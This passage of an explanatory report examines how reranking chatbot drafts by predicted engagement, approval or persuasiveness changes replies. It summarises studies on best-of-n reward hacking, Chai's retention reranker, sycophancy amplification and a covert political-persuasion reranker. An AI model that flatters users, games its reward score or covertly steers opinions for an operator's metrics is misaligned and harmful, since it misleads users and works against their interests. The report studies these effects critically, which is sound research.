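Both methods start from the base policy and reweight its replies towards high scores. Best-of-n weights a reply only by its rank and never multiplies its probability by more than $n$. The exponential's weights also depend on how far apart the scores are, and the operator can make them as steep as they like. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that the two methods become equivalent in the limit under certain conditions. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with an idealized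 version of the exponential on the same pool of 8,192 replies per prompt and found that performance grew with the amount of preference data in the same way for both.

Gao and colleagues tested both methods in practice against the same reward models, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality cheaply. Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. They suggest this is because best-of-n always searches near the original model, whereas each training step starts where the last one ended. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores rather than equal divergence. They concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare different kinds of optimization, because a model can change a lot in ways that don't affect the score, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter its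 behaviour substantially.

Training can therefore produce behaviour that a reranker can't practically reach, but how much this matters depends on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write programs that draw pictures. By extrapolation, an early checkpoint would have needed about a million candidates per task to match the model after further training. The same paper cites work by Yue and colleagues on mathematics problems, where a hundred to a thousand candidates were enough. Flattery and reassurance are probably closer to the mathematics case, or need even fewer candidates, because ordinary models routinely produce both.

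A score that works well in a reranker may be a poor one to train on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Steering replies by user reactions is therefore easier for an operator with a reranker in one respect, because the reward model only has to rank the replies correctly.

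### When more selection makes replies worse

In the bell-curve model, a poor score just wastes effort. The real effect grows more slowly as drafts are added, but it never falls. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues it did fall. True quality rose at first and then declined, while the reward model's score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, their best-of-n results fitted

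$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $R$ is the gain in true quality and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They had chosen this form using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000.

The more drafts a reranker compares, the more likely it is that the winner ranks first because of an error in the score. This is called *over-optimization*, or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

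Under the density $nF^{n-1}$, adding drafts raises the probability only of replies above the quantile $e^{-1/n}$, which is the 78th percentile for four drafts, the 94th for sixteen and the 98th for fifty. Each increase in $n$ shifts probability towards a smaller group of top-scoring replies, and it improves the result only if the true quality of those replies is higher, on a suitably weighted average, than that of the replies below them. Khalaf and colleagues proved that true quality can change direction at most once as $n$ grows. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

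In a synthetic test, the score agreed with true quality everywhere except in its top few percent, where quality fell as the score rose. If the score is wrong only for the top 5% of replies, the reranker shows one of those replies 19% of the time with four drafts, 56% with sixteen and 92% with fifty. With enough drafts, nearly all the replies users see can therefore be ones the score gets wrong, even though it is right about the other 95%. With four drafts, the headache app would probably still be in the range where more drafts improve quality, unless its score were bad from the start.

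Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the best number of drafts depends on the base policy and the score. Their key quantity is *coverage*, written $C$, which measures how hard it is to find the replies of some better policy by drawing from the base policy. If the better policy gives only a kind of reply that the base policy gives one time in fifty, and is otherwise the same, $C$ is 50. Let $\varepsilon$ be the score's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary replies. With rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

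$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\;\varepsilon,$$

up to constant factors and once $n$ is large enough. The left-hand term shrinks as extra drafts make it likelier that a good reply is among them. The right-hand term grows because selection can multiply the probability of a reply, and of whatever error its score contains, by as much as $n$. The best compromise has $n$ proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, up to a logarithm.

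In their experiments, the effect of selection depended heavily on the reward model used to score the drafts. Phi-3-Mini, a small model, wrote 8,192 drafts for each school mathematics problem. Selecting with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while selecting with the strongest raised it by 13.1%.

Coverage applies to undesirable replies too. If the policy that would retain users best differs from the base policy only in reassuring them more often, the base policy covers it well, and choosing from a handful of drafts will bring the model's behaviour much closer to it.

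In all this work, "true quality" means whatever the experimenters chose to measure. For an operator that wants users to write back, over-optimization means showing replies that the reward model wrongly predicts users will answer. But a user with a headache wants to know what is wrong, and even a perfect prediction of who writes back is an imperfect measure of whether a reply helps with that. The benefit to the user could therefore peak and then decline as the system chooses among more drafts, even while the operator's own metrics keep improving.

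### Hedging against a bad score

The simplest remedy is to use fewer drafts. *Soft best-of-n* offers finer control. The software draws $n$ replies as before but picks among them at random, showing reply $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is a draw from the base policy, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose the headache app's four drafts have predicted chances of an answer of 30%, 32%, 35% and 50%. With $\lambda = 10$, the app shows the last draft about two times in three, while ordinary best-of-n would show it every time.

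Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many drafts. Its only parameter is $\mu$, and its results come very close to the ideal exponential solution from reinforcement learning. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the divergences of the two methods differ by less than 0.007 at the same average score. By adjusting $\mu$, an operator could therefore approximate a range of trained models without training any of them.

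Either parameter still has to be set, and Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, does this by looking for the point where more selection stops improving true quality. In the synthetic test with the faulty top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when there were around fifty or more drafts.

Huang and colleagues use a more cautious method that weights replies by how far their scores exceed a threshold, which limits how much any one high score can count. The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as drafts are added. With the weakest reward model on the school mathematics questions, it turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of about 1%, within the margin of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the method is too conservative in practice and rejects better replies that are slightly unusual. The paper proposes lowering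 the scores only of replies that look unlike those the reward model normally handles.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the use of average reward to judge these methods. They prove that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal, unlike the earlier alternatives, if the aim is to beat the base policy in as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking, but a simple variant removes this problem. Counting wins suits reward models that learn from comparisons, but it treats a slightly worse reply the same as a disastrous one, so average reward seems the better measure for harm to users.

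Evidence from robotics suggests that the gains may be modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates in robot-control models. The better settings beat the unsteered model by eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both task performance and safety under every kind of scoring error.

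HedgeTune also has to be calibrated on examples whose true quality is known. The headache app could get these by paying doctors to grade a sample of its drafts, which would show how far it can optimize its score before the medical advice gets worse. An operator that cares only about getting replies from users would calibrate on those replies instead, and hedging would make its reranker better at getting them.

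## What happens when replies are ranked by predicted approval or engagement?

The headache app is invented, but Chai Research ran a very similar system on live users. The company's app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues described what happened when they added a reranker to it. Theirs is still the clearest published account of ranking replies by predicted engagement, but it is dated, because the chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model far less capable than current assistants.

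The team fine-tuned the chatbot, GPT-J, on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. A reward model built on GPT-2 chose among the chatbot's four drafts, using only the end of the conversation as input. The smallest version of the reward model was about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size.

### Labels from ordinary use

The team took its labels from what users did next, so nobody had to read conversations and mark the engaging replies. A reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of messages. Requiring two further messages worked better than requiring one, and requiring more than two didn't help. Under another label, a reply passed if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different answer. The app also asked for star ratings on 5% of replies.

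The continuation label suits a companion app better than it would suit the headache app, where a user who gets a complete answer and leaves would count as a failure.

These labels cost almost nothing, and Chai had 50 million partial conversations. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. An operator with a popular app and a small reward model may therefore be able to select replies more effectively than one with a large reward model and few users.

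### The live tests

Chai first compared users who had the reranker with users who didn't, usually for twelve hours, and measured the average length of their conversations. Promising rerankers went on to a slower test with new users, in groups of at least 10,000, which measured how many were still using the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. One of these tests compared different selection targets, with these changes relative to having no reranker:

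| Selection target | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continuation lengthened conversations the most but brought the fewest people back. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between continuation and the other targets looks real, while the gap between "no new reply" and "both" could be chance. A user who asks for a new reply is rejecting the old one, and an operator who wanted return visits did better by selecting replies to avoid those requests than by selecting for continuation.

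The star ratings also suggest that most of the benefit came from filtering out bad replies. Users gave the top rating, four stars, 84% of the time. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%. One that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened them by only 1%, which is within the margin of error.

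Going from four drafts to eight lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and going from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. These gains roughly match the bell-curve model of selection, with no sign of a decline up to sixteen drafts. But Chai stayed with four. Each doubling doubled the cost of generating replies, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by about 3%, while two seconds shortened them by about 6%.

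The same reward model also worked on a second chatbot, Pygmalion. Without a reranker, Pygmalion's conversations were 16% longer than those of Chai's own chatbot. With one, they were 54% longer, close to the sum of the separate effects of changing the chatbot and adding the reranker. An operator could apparently replace the chatbot and keep the reranker, but both chatbots were versions of GPT-J, so this is weak evidence about very different models.

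### What Chai left unmeasured

Parts of the paper are unfinished. Some results are still the placeholder "X%", and the text includes a note to add a hypothesis. According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the tables is 51%.

A more serious problem is that conversation length is defined to exclude every conversation of more than 100 messages. The exclusion has a statistical reason, because a few enormous conversations can make an average meaningless. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but more than 6,000 ran past 500 messages and about one in a thousand ran past 5,000. If the reranker led some people into very heavy use, most of that use would not show up in this measure.

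Irvine and colleagues also didn't measure whether users were better or worse off, or describe how the replies had changed. People may have chatted longer with a fictional character because it was more fun, or because they were lonely and found it harder to stop. The retention figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What selection by approval does to content

Better evidence on content comes from experiments with *preference models*, which are reward models trained on people's choices between two replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe how the two replies differed in 15,000 such choices. All else equal, people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful.

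The researchers then drew up to 32 replies per prompt from an early Claude model and selected among them with the preference model used to train Claude 2. Selecting for predicted approval in this way reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting a wrong answer the user had suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it left more sycophancy than when the same preference model scored replies as if the user had begun the conversation by asking for the truth.

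A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it ranked the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues then told a model to be sycophantic and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring of 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful replies above sycophantic ones.

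Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when selection helps and when it hurts. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $F$ be the reply's quantile in the scorer's ranking, as before. Choosing the best of $n$ changes the share of agreeing replies by

$$n \,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\; F^{\,n-1}\right).$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing replies are over-represented near the top of the ranking. Because users see only the top-ranked draft, a scorer that scores corrections higher on average can still promote agreement. Suppose a tenth of all drafts agree with a user's mistake. Most of these are clumsy and fill the bottom 6% of the ranking, but the rest are warm and fluent enough to fill the top 4%. Users would see agreement 10% of the time without selection, 8% when the reply is the best of two drafts,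 15% with four and 48% with sixteen.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then ran ordinary best-of-n, generating more drafts increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

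The effect of ranking depends heavily on the scorer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested public reward models on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, and measured how often they stopped doing so when the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from about 12% for one model, on questions paired with plausible-sounding wrong answers, to 87% for another on school mathematics. The paper also tried to remove the part of each model's internal activity that separates agreement from disagreement. This cut one model's rate from 36.5% to 16% on one test, but raised another's from 76% to 89%.

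Flattery also has sources other than approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before any preference training. The preference stage raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Approval may add less sycophancy than people often assume, but even a model never trained on approval can give a reranker plenty of flattering drafts to choose from.

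### Clicks on suggested questions

Many assistants show suggested questions under a reply, and companies can easily count how often users click them. These suggestions shape a conversation differently from a reranked reply, because when a user clicks one, text the company wrote becomes the user's next message.

ByteDance trained the system that suggests questions in its Cici assistant on 950,000 pairs, each with one question a user clicked and one the user ignored. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Clicks to Preference* that people tended to click whatever came first, so the researchers kept only cases where someone had skipped an earlier suggestion and clicked a later one. In a week-long live test, the resulting system raised click-through by 34% over a model that relied on a prompt alone.

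The suggestions also became more useful. Across 100 conversations with three suggestions each, the number of useful suggestions rose by 80, according to human experts who reviewed grades from another model. When the researchers removed the click-trained scorer and kept the other rewards, the gain was only 44. This is good evidence that clicks can carry information about usefulness. But when the researchers removed a penalty for text that was improbable under the original model, the system sometimes produced useless, malformed strings that scored well.

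Other results are less reassuring. *ToolRec* (2026) describes a live test on an on-device assistant in April 2026. The best preference-training method raised clicks by 4.7%, but every method tested made suggestions less relevant than those of the untuned model. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) found a "significant discrepancy" between what annotators preferred and what users clicked.

Clicks are also noisy. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), training on raw clicks lowered click-through, while training on the output of a model that predicted click-through raised it. A company that wants more clicks therefore has a reason to build a model that predicts how its users will react.

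Some reactions are much better evidence of quality than a click. Scheduling a property visit is one, because few people will take the time to see a flat that doesn't suit them. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) tested a reranker in a conversational property search between April and May 2026, and users scheduled 4.8% more visits through it. However, this reranker ordered listings and did not change the assistant's own words.

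### Does approval mostly track quality?

A company could defend these layers by arguing that people mostly approve of good replies, so ranking by approval mostly ranks by quality. Much of the evidence supports this. Chai's users came back more often when the reranker avoided replies that people would reject, ByteDance's experts liked the suggestions that users clicked, and selecting answers with the Claude 2 preference model made them less sycophantic in two of the tests.

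In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a Meta AI user will put a heart on a reply. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. Predicted hearts generally rose with helpfulness but fell as safety rose, partly because users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one.

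The team then trained the assistant on this score along with scores for helpfulness and safety. Giving hearts more weight increased them by 28% in a live test, but the helpfulness and safety scores both fell. The assistant became bubblier, and too much weight on hearts could produce sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The team used the score for training rather than reranking, but a reranker using the same score would favour the same sort of reply whenever the drafts included one.

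So the defence is probably right about most messages but wrong about some important ones, such as those where the user already believes something false or the right reply is a refusal. An operator who looks only at averages can see quality improve while the replies to those users get worse. In the headache app, the main concern is the user who has already decided that the headache is a brain tumour, or that it's nothing.

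The sycophancy experiments may understate how much ranking by predicted approval favours sycophantic replies. Their scorers were trained largely on the judgements of hired raters, who usually don't share the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. In a product, the user who holds that belief also gives the thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that scores learned from people rating answers to their own questions will be more sycophantic for this reason, but they didn't test this. An operator could test it fairly cheaply by having independent experts grade both the replies its reranker shows and the drafts it discards.

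### What companies use now

Companies have published much more about training on predicted reactions than about using them to rerank replies. Irvine and colleagues had hoped to build a data "fly-wheel", in which new conversations would keep improving both the chatbot and its reward model. A follow-up from Chai, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), instead combined three fairly small models, and again measured success by engagement and retention.

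*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of Meta's model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward, because signals from users were noisy. But it also predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions in best-of-n selection to choose replies for the next round of training, which updated the model's weights. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested on the public increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth.

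Suggestions trained on clicks are in use today. *InitGen* (2026) reports live tests of the opening suggestions in a production assistant, in which adding location and profile information raised click-through by 11.6%.

It is not publicly known whether any large general-purpose assistant reranks its replies by predicted approval. One reason to doubt it is that reranking is expensive, since it requires extra drafts for every message, while training requires them only once. But the lack of public reports is weak evidence that no assistant does this, because companies choose what to publish and usually report improvements over an undisclosed baseline. Han and colleagues, for example, give the correlation between predicted and actual hearts but redact the numbers on the chart behind it. Nie and colleagues, writing from one of the largest companies in the field, call the development of conversational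 AI "largely opaque".

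## Does choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness change people's minds?

Chai's reranker kept people talking for longer, but the company did not measure whether the conversations changed anyone's views. A reranker can instead score each draft reply on how much it is likely to change the user's opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested such a reranker in Britain in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. It made weaker models clearly more persuasive and stronger ones slightly more persuasive, but the researchers had already instructed every model to persuade.

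### How the experiment worked

The researchers ran three studies with 76,977 UK adults and used the reranker in the second and third. Each participant saw a political statement, such as one saying that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. They then chatted with a model by text and answered the same questions again. They could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

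Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the model to persuade the participant to agree with the statement without revealing that aim, using one of eight randomly chosen approaches, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. A control group chatted with a model about a harmless topic such as dogs, cats or working from home. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the chat, in points on the 0–100 scale.

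The researchers trained the reward model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations from the first study. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict, from the part so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, ratings of the conversation, and whether the latest reply would get a thumbs-up. In the second study, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The third study used 20 candidates, according to the paper's preprint.

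This score estimates how the whole conversation will end, whereas the one in the headache app predicts only one message ahead. A reply can therefore score highly by setting up a later argument.

The method is an inference-time layer, although the paper calls it "persuasion post-training", which usually means further training of the model itself. Training changed only the reward model's weights, not the persuading model's, and the paper's glossary describes the component as "a best-of-k re-ranker at each turn".

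### What the reranker added

The second study covered two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Both studies also covered proprietary models that their developers had already trained heavily.

| Models | Drafts per turn | Change in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 12 | +2.32 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 12 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | 20 | +0.80 |

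Without the reranker, the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average. The reranker made them about a third more persuasive. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It was also more persuasive than the larger Llama without a reranker, which moved opinions by 8.1 points and took roughly fifty times as much computation to train.

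The gain of 2.32 points is an average, so everyone may have moved a little further, or one person in ten may have moved about 23 points further while the others were unaffected.

Averaging the two studies, weighted by precision, gives a gain of 0.63 points from the reranker, on top of the proprietary models' 9.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the p-value in the second study implies a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, just wide enough to include a true gain of 0.8. The extra drafts in the third study explain little, because the best of twenty scores is on average only about 15% further above the mean than the best of twelve.

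### How well can models predict persuasion?

Suppose the gain on the Llama models built up evenly over seven turns. Each choice among twelve drafts then added

$$\frac{2.32}{7} \approx 0.33 \text{ points}.$$

A user probably wouldn't notice a nudge of that size in any single reply. In the bell-curve model of selection, the gain from the best of twelve is $1.63\,\rho\,\sigma_X$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real persuasiveness and $\sigma_X$ is how much the drafts for one turn vary in real persuasiveness. That puts $\rho\,\sigma_X$ at about 0.20. We can't work out $\rho$ and $\sigma_X$ separately from this experiment, because a good predictor choosing among similar drafts could produce the same gain as a poor predictor choosing among varied ones.

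*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence on $\rho$. It tested five language models on replies from Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Each test item paired a successful reply with a similarly worded unsuccessful one from the same discussion. The models picked the successful reply between 54% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

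The lowest figure came from a model that scored each reply without being given the original post. The highest came from OpenAI's o3, which rated each reply on six rhetorical strategies, and a small trained classifier then combined the ratings. When given both replies together, the models tended to pick the second one regardless of its content.

Under the bell-curve assumptions, the higher-scoring of two replies is also the more persuasive one with probability

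$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Success rates of 54% to 65% therefore correspond to correlations of 0.12 to 0.44. These estimates are rough. They may be too low because each verdict came from one person, so even a perfect judge of what persuades most people would get some of the pairs wrong.

Correlations in that range would mean that the Llama models' drafts varied by between 0.5 and 1.7 points per turn. A variation of 1.7 points is hard to believe, since a whole turn moved opinions by only about one point on average. The reward model's correlation was therefore probably near the top of the range or above it. This is plausible because the reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real outcomes, while the language models in the forum test had no training on persuasion data.

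Politics may also be one of the harder subjects in which to predict persuasiveness. With the combined ratings, the five models identified the winning argument 64% to 69% of the time in discussions of food and culture, but 59% to 65% of the time in economics and politics. All five models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may predict better.

Labruna and colleagues also had models predict how much money people would donate after a conversation. With simple prompts, the predictions were typically off by more than 100, compared with less than 5 for a trained predictor. Such errors don't necessarily hurt a reranker, because it uses only the order of the scores.

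When Rand (2025), who coauthored the persuasion study, announced the preprint on a mailing list, the researcher Thomas Costello asked whether the reward model had learned which messages persuade people or which people are easy to persuade. The gain on the Llama models must have come from differences between messages, because all twelve drafts at each turn were for the same person. But the average effect can't rule out Costello's other suggestion, that the reranker learned mainly what works on people who were ready to change their minds.

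### Why copying persuasive conversations didn't work

The researchers also tried to make the Llama models themselves more persuasive by fine-tuning them on about 9,000 conversations from the first study in which participants' views had moved much further than their background and earlier views would predict. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, and combining it with the reranker gave no detectable extra benefit.

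This is probably because most of the variation in how far people move comes from things other than the model's words. Suppose the persuasiveness of drafts has a standard deviation of 0.5 points per turn, or about 1.3 points over seven independent turns, while participants' opinion shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points. The wording in the quarter of conversations with the largest shifts would then be only about 0.15 points more persuasive than average, so fine-tuning on them would mostly reproduce wording that happened to coincide with large shifts. A reward model trained on the same noisy outcomes can average over tens of thousands of them and then apply what it has learned at every turn.

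Fine-tuning on a reranker's choices, as with the headache app's logs, would depend much less on luck, because a reranker selects replies by a consistent criterion.

### Why stronger models gained less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models give more consistent replies, so the reranker's options differ less. In the formula, that means a smaller $\sigma_X$. If the reward model ranked every model's drafts equally well, the pooled result would imply that the proprietary models' drafts varied only about a quarter as much in persuasiveness as the Llama models' drafts.

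Similarity among the drafts is a plausible explanation, but the reward model may instead have been worse at telling good drafts from better ones. An operator whose drafts are too alike can ask for more varied ones, but one whose reward model is weak needs more data on what persuades people.

The researchers also argue that their estimate is probably a lower bound on what such a reranker could do, because the reranker compared only replies to the same prompt. The model used one of eight approaches in each conversation, and several were poor. Asking about people's moral values, for example, worked significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. If the model had that approach, the reranker could only pick the best of twelve replies about moral values, not switch to one full of evidence.

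A commercial system could draft replies under several prompts and rank them all together. The gain would probably be larger, because the drafts would vary more and the reward model had already been trained on conversations from a range of approaches. The study didn't test this.

The lower bound applies only to models instructed to persuade, so it doesn't estimate how much a reranker could change people's minds by choosing among an ordinary assistant's replies.

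### More claims, and a smaller share of true ones

The reranked Llama conversations contained 1.15 more factual claims on average, and the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 and counted those above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

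Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims is a key reason some conversations persuade more than others. Across their eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the reranker's 2.32 points. Each extra claim may matter more when a conversation contains few claims, but the reranker probably also selected for something else, such as which claims to make or how to respond to an objection.

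The loss of accuracy doesn't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion. When Llama 3.1 405B was told to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The reward model wasn't designed to favor or penalize false claims. An operator could therefore probably fix the accuracy problem by adding a fact-checking step to such a reranker, and the product would still change users' opinions almost as much.

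Users can't be relied on to do this checking. In later experiments (described below) by many of the same researchers, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

Accuracy falls further when an operator combines several methods. The researchers looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, personal information and training method used. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

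### Compared with a prompt

An operator can get a similar or larger gain in persuasiveness from a prompt, which needs one draft per turn instead of the reranker's twelve. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The reranker added almost exactly that much to the Llama models, and less than a third as much to the proprietary ones.

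But the prompt can reduce accuracy more. With it, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The developer's training affected persuasiveness even more than the prompt did. The March version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size.

### Compared with expert persuaders

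Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give a sense of how large these gains are. They randomly assigned people to discuss a UK policy by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included championship debaters who had weeks to prepare, and the best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, given the evidence prompt from the earlier study. The paper's description of the AI persuaders doesn't mention a reranker.

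| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The reranker added 2.32 points to the Llama models, which is about half of AI's lead over the elite debaters, and 0.63 points to the proprietary models, about a seventh of that lead. Even without a reranker, good models with a good prompt are already far more persuasive than skilled people.

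Shortening and slowing the AI's replies at inference time had a larger effect than the reranker, in the opposite direction. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with the coached debaters. Its average number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The test changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. But it suggests that ordinary product settings can affect persuasion more than a layer built to persuade.

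Much of the persuasive effect of AI conversations wears off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the earlier study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month. Neither follow-up covered reranked conversations. If the reranker's 2.32 points faded at the same rates, about 0.9 would remain after one month and 0.3 after five to ten months. Daily use of a product could keep renewing the effect, but neither study tested daily conversations.

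The AI also persuaded participants to give more to charity than professional canvassers did, by an average of 14.7 pence out of a £1 bonus. But when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Would selection alone turn a helpful assistant?

In the reranking experiment, the models had instructions to persuade both with and without the reranker. The result therefore shows that reranking can make a model more persuasive when it is already trying to persuade, but not that reranking can make a helpful assistant start persuading users.

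That second question matters more for the headache app and for most real products, whose models are instructed to help. To test it, an experiment could give two groups the same assistant with an ordinary prompt. At each turn, one group would see a randomly chosen draft, while the other would see the draft that a reward model predicted would move them furthest towards some position. If the second group's opinions shifted further in that direction, selection alone would have caused the difference.

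There are two reasons to expect an effect in ordinary conversations. These conversations can influence people even when the model isn't prompted to persuade, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues and by Yousefi and Madsen on how chatbots shift political views. An assistant's drafts may also differ in which side they favour, whereas a model instructed to persuade argues for the same side every time. The reranker could therefore have more varied drafts to choose from than it had in the experiment.

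But a well-trained assistant may give much the same balanced summary in every draft when asked a political question, and the weak results for the proprietary models suggest that this similarity limits the effect of selection. If so, selection might have more effect on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, than on political ones, such as carbon taxes.

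## What can a tuned system prompt or a planning agent add?

A new system prompt changes the drafts that a reranker has to choose from. If the headache app's model almost never recommends the operator's video consultations, adding "recommend our video consultations" to its prompt can make it do so most of the time, without changing the weights or generating extra drafts.

A reranker like Chai's is also limited to selecting replies for their chance of getting another message from the user now. A planning agent can choose a message for what it makes possible three messages later.

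### Prompt optimization as a loop

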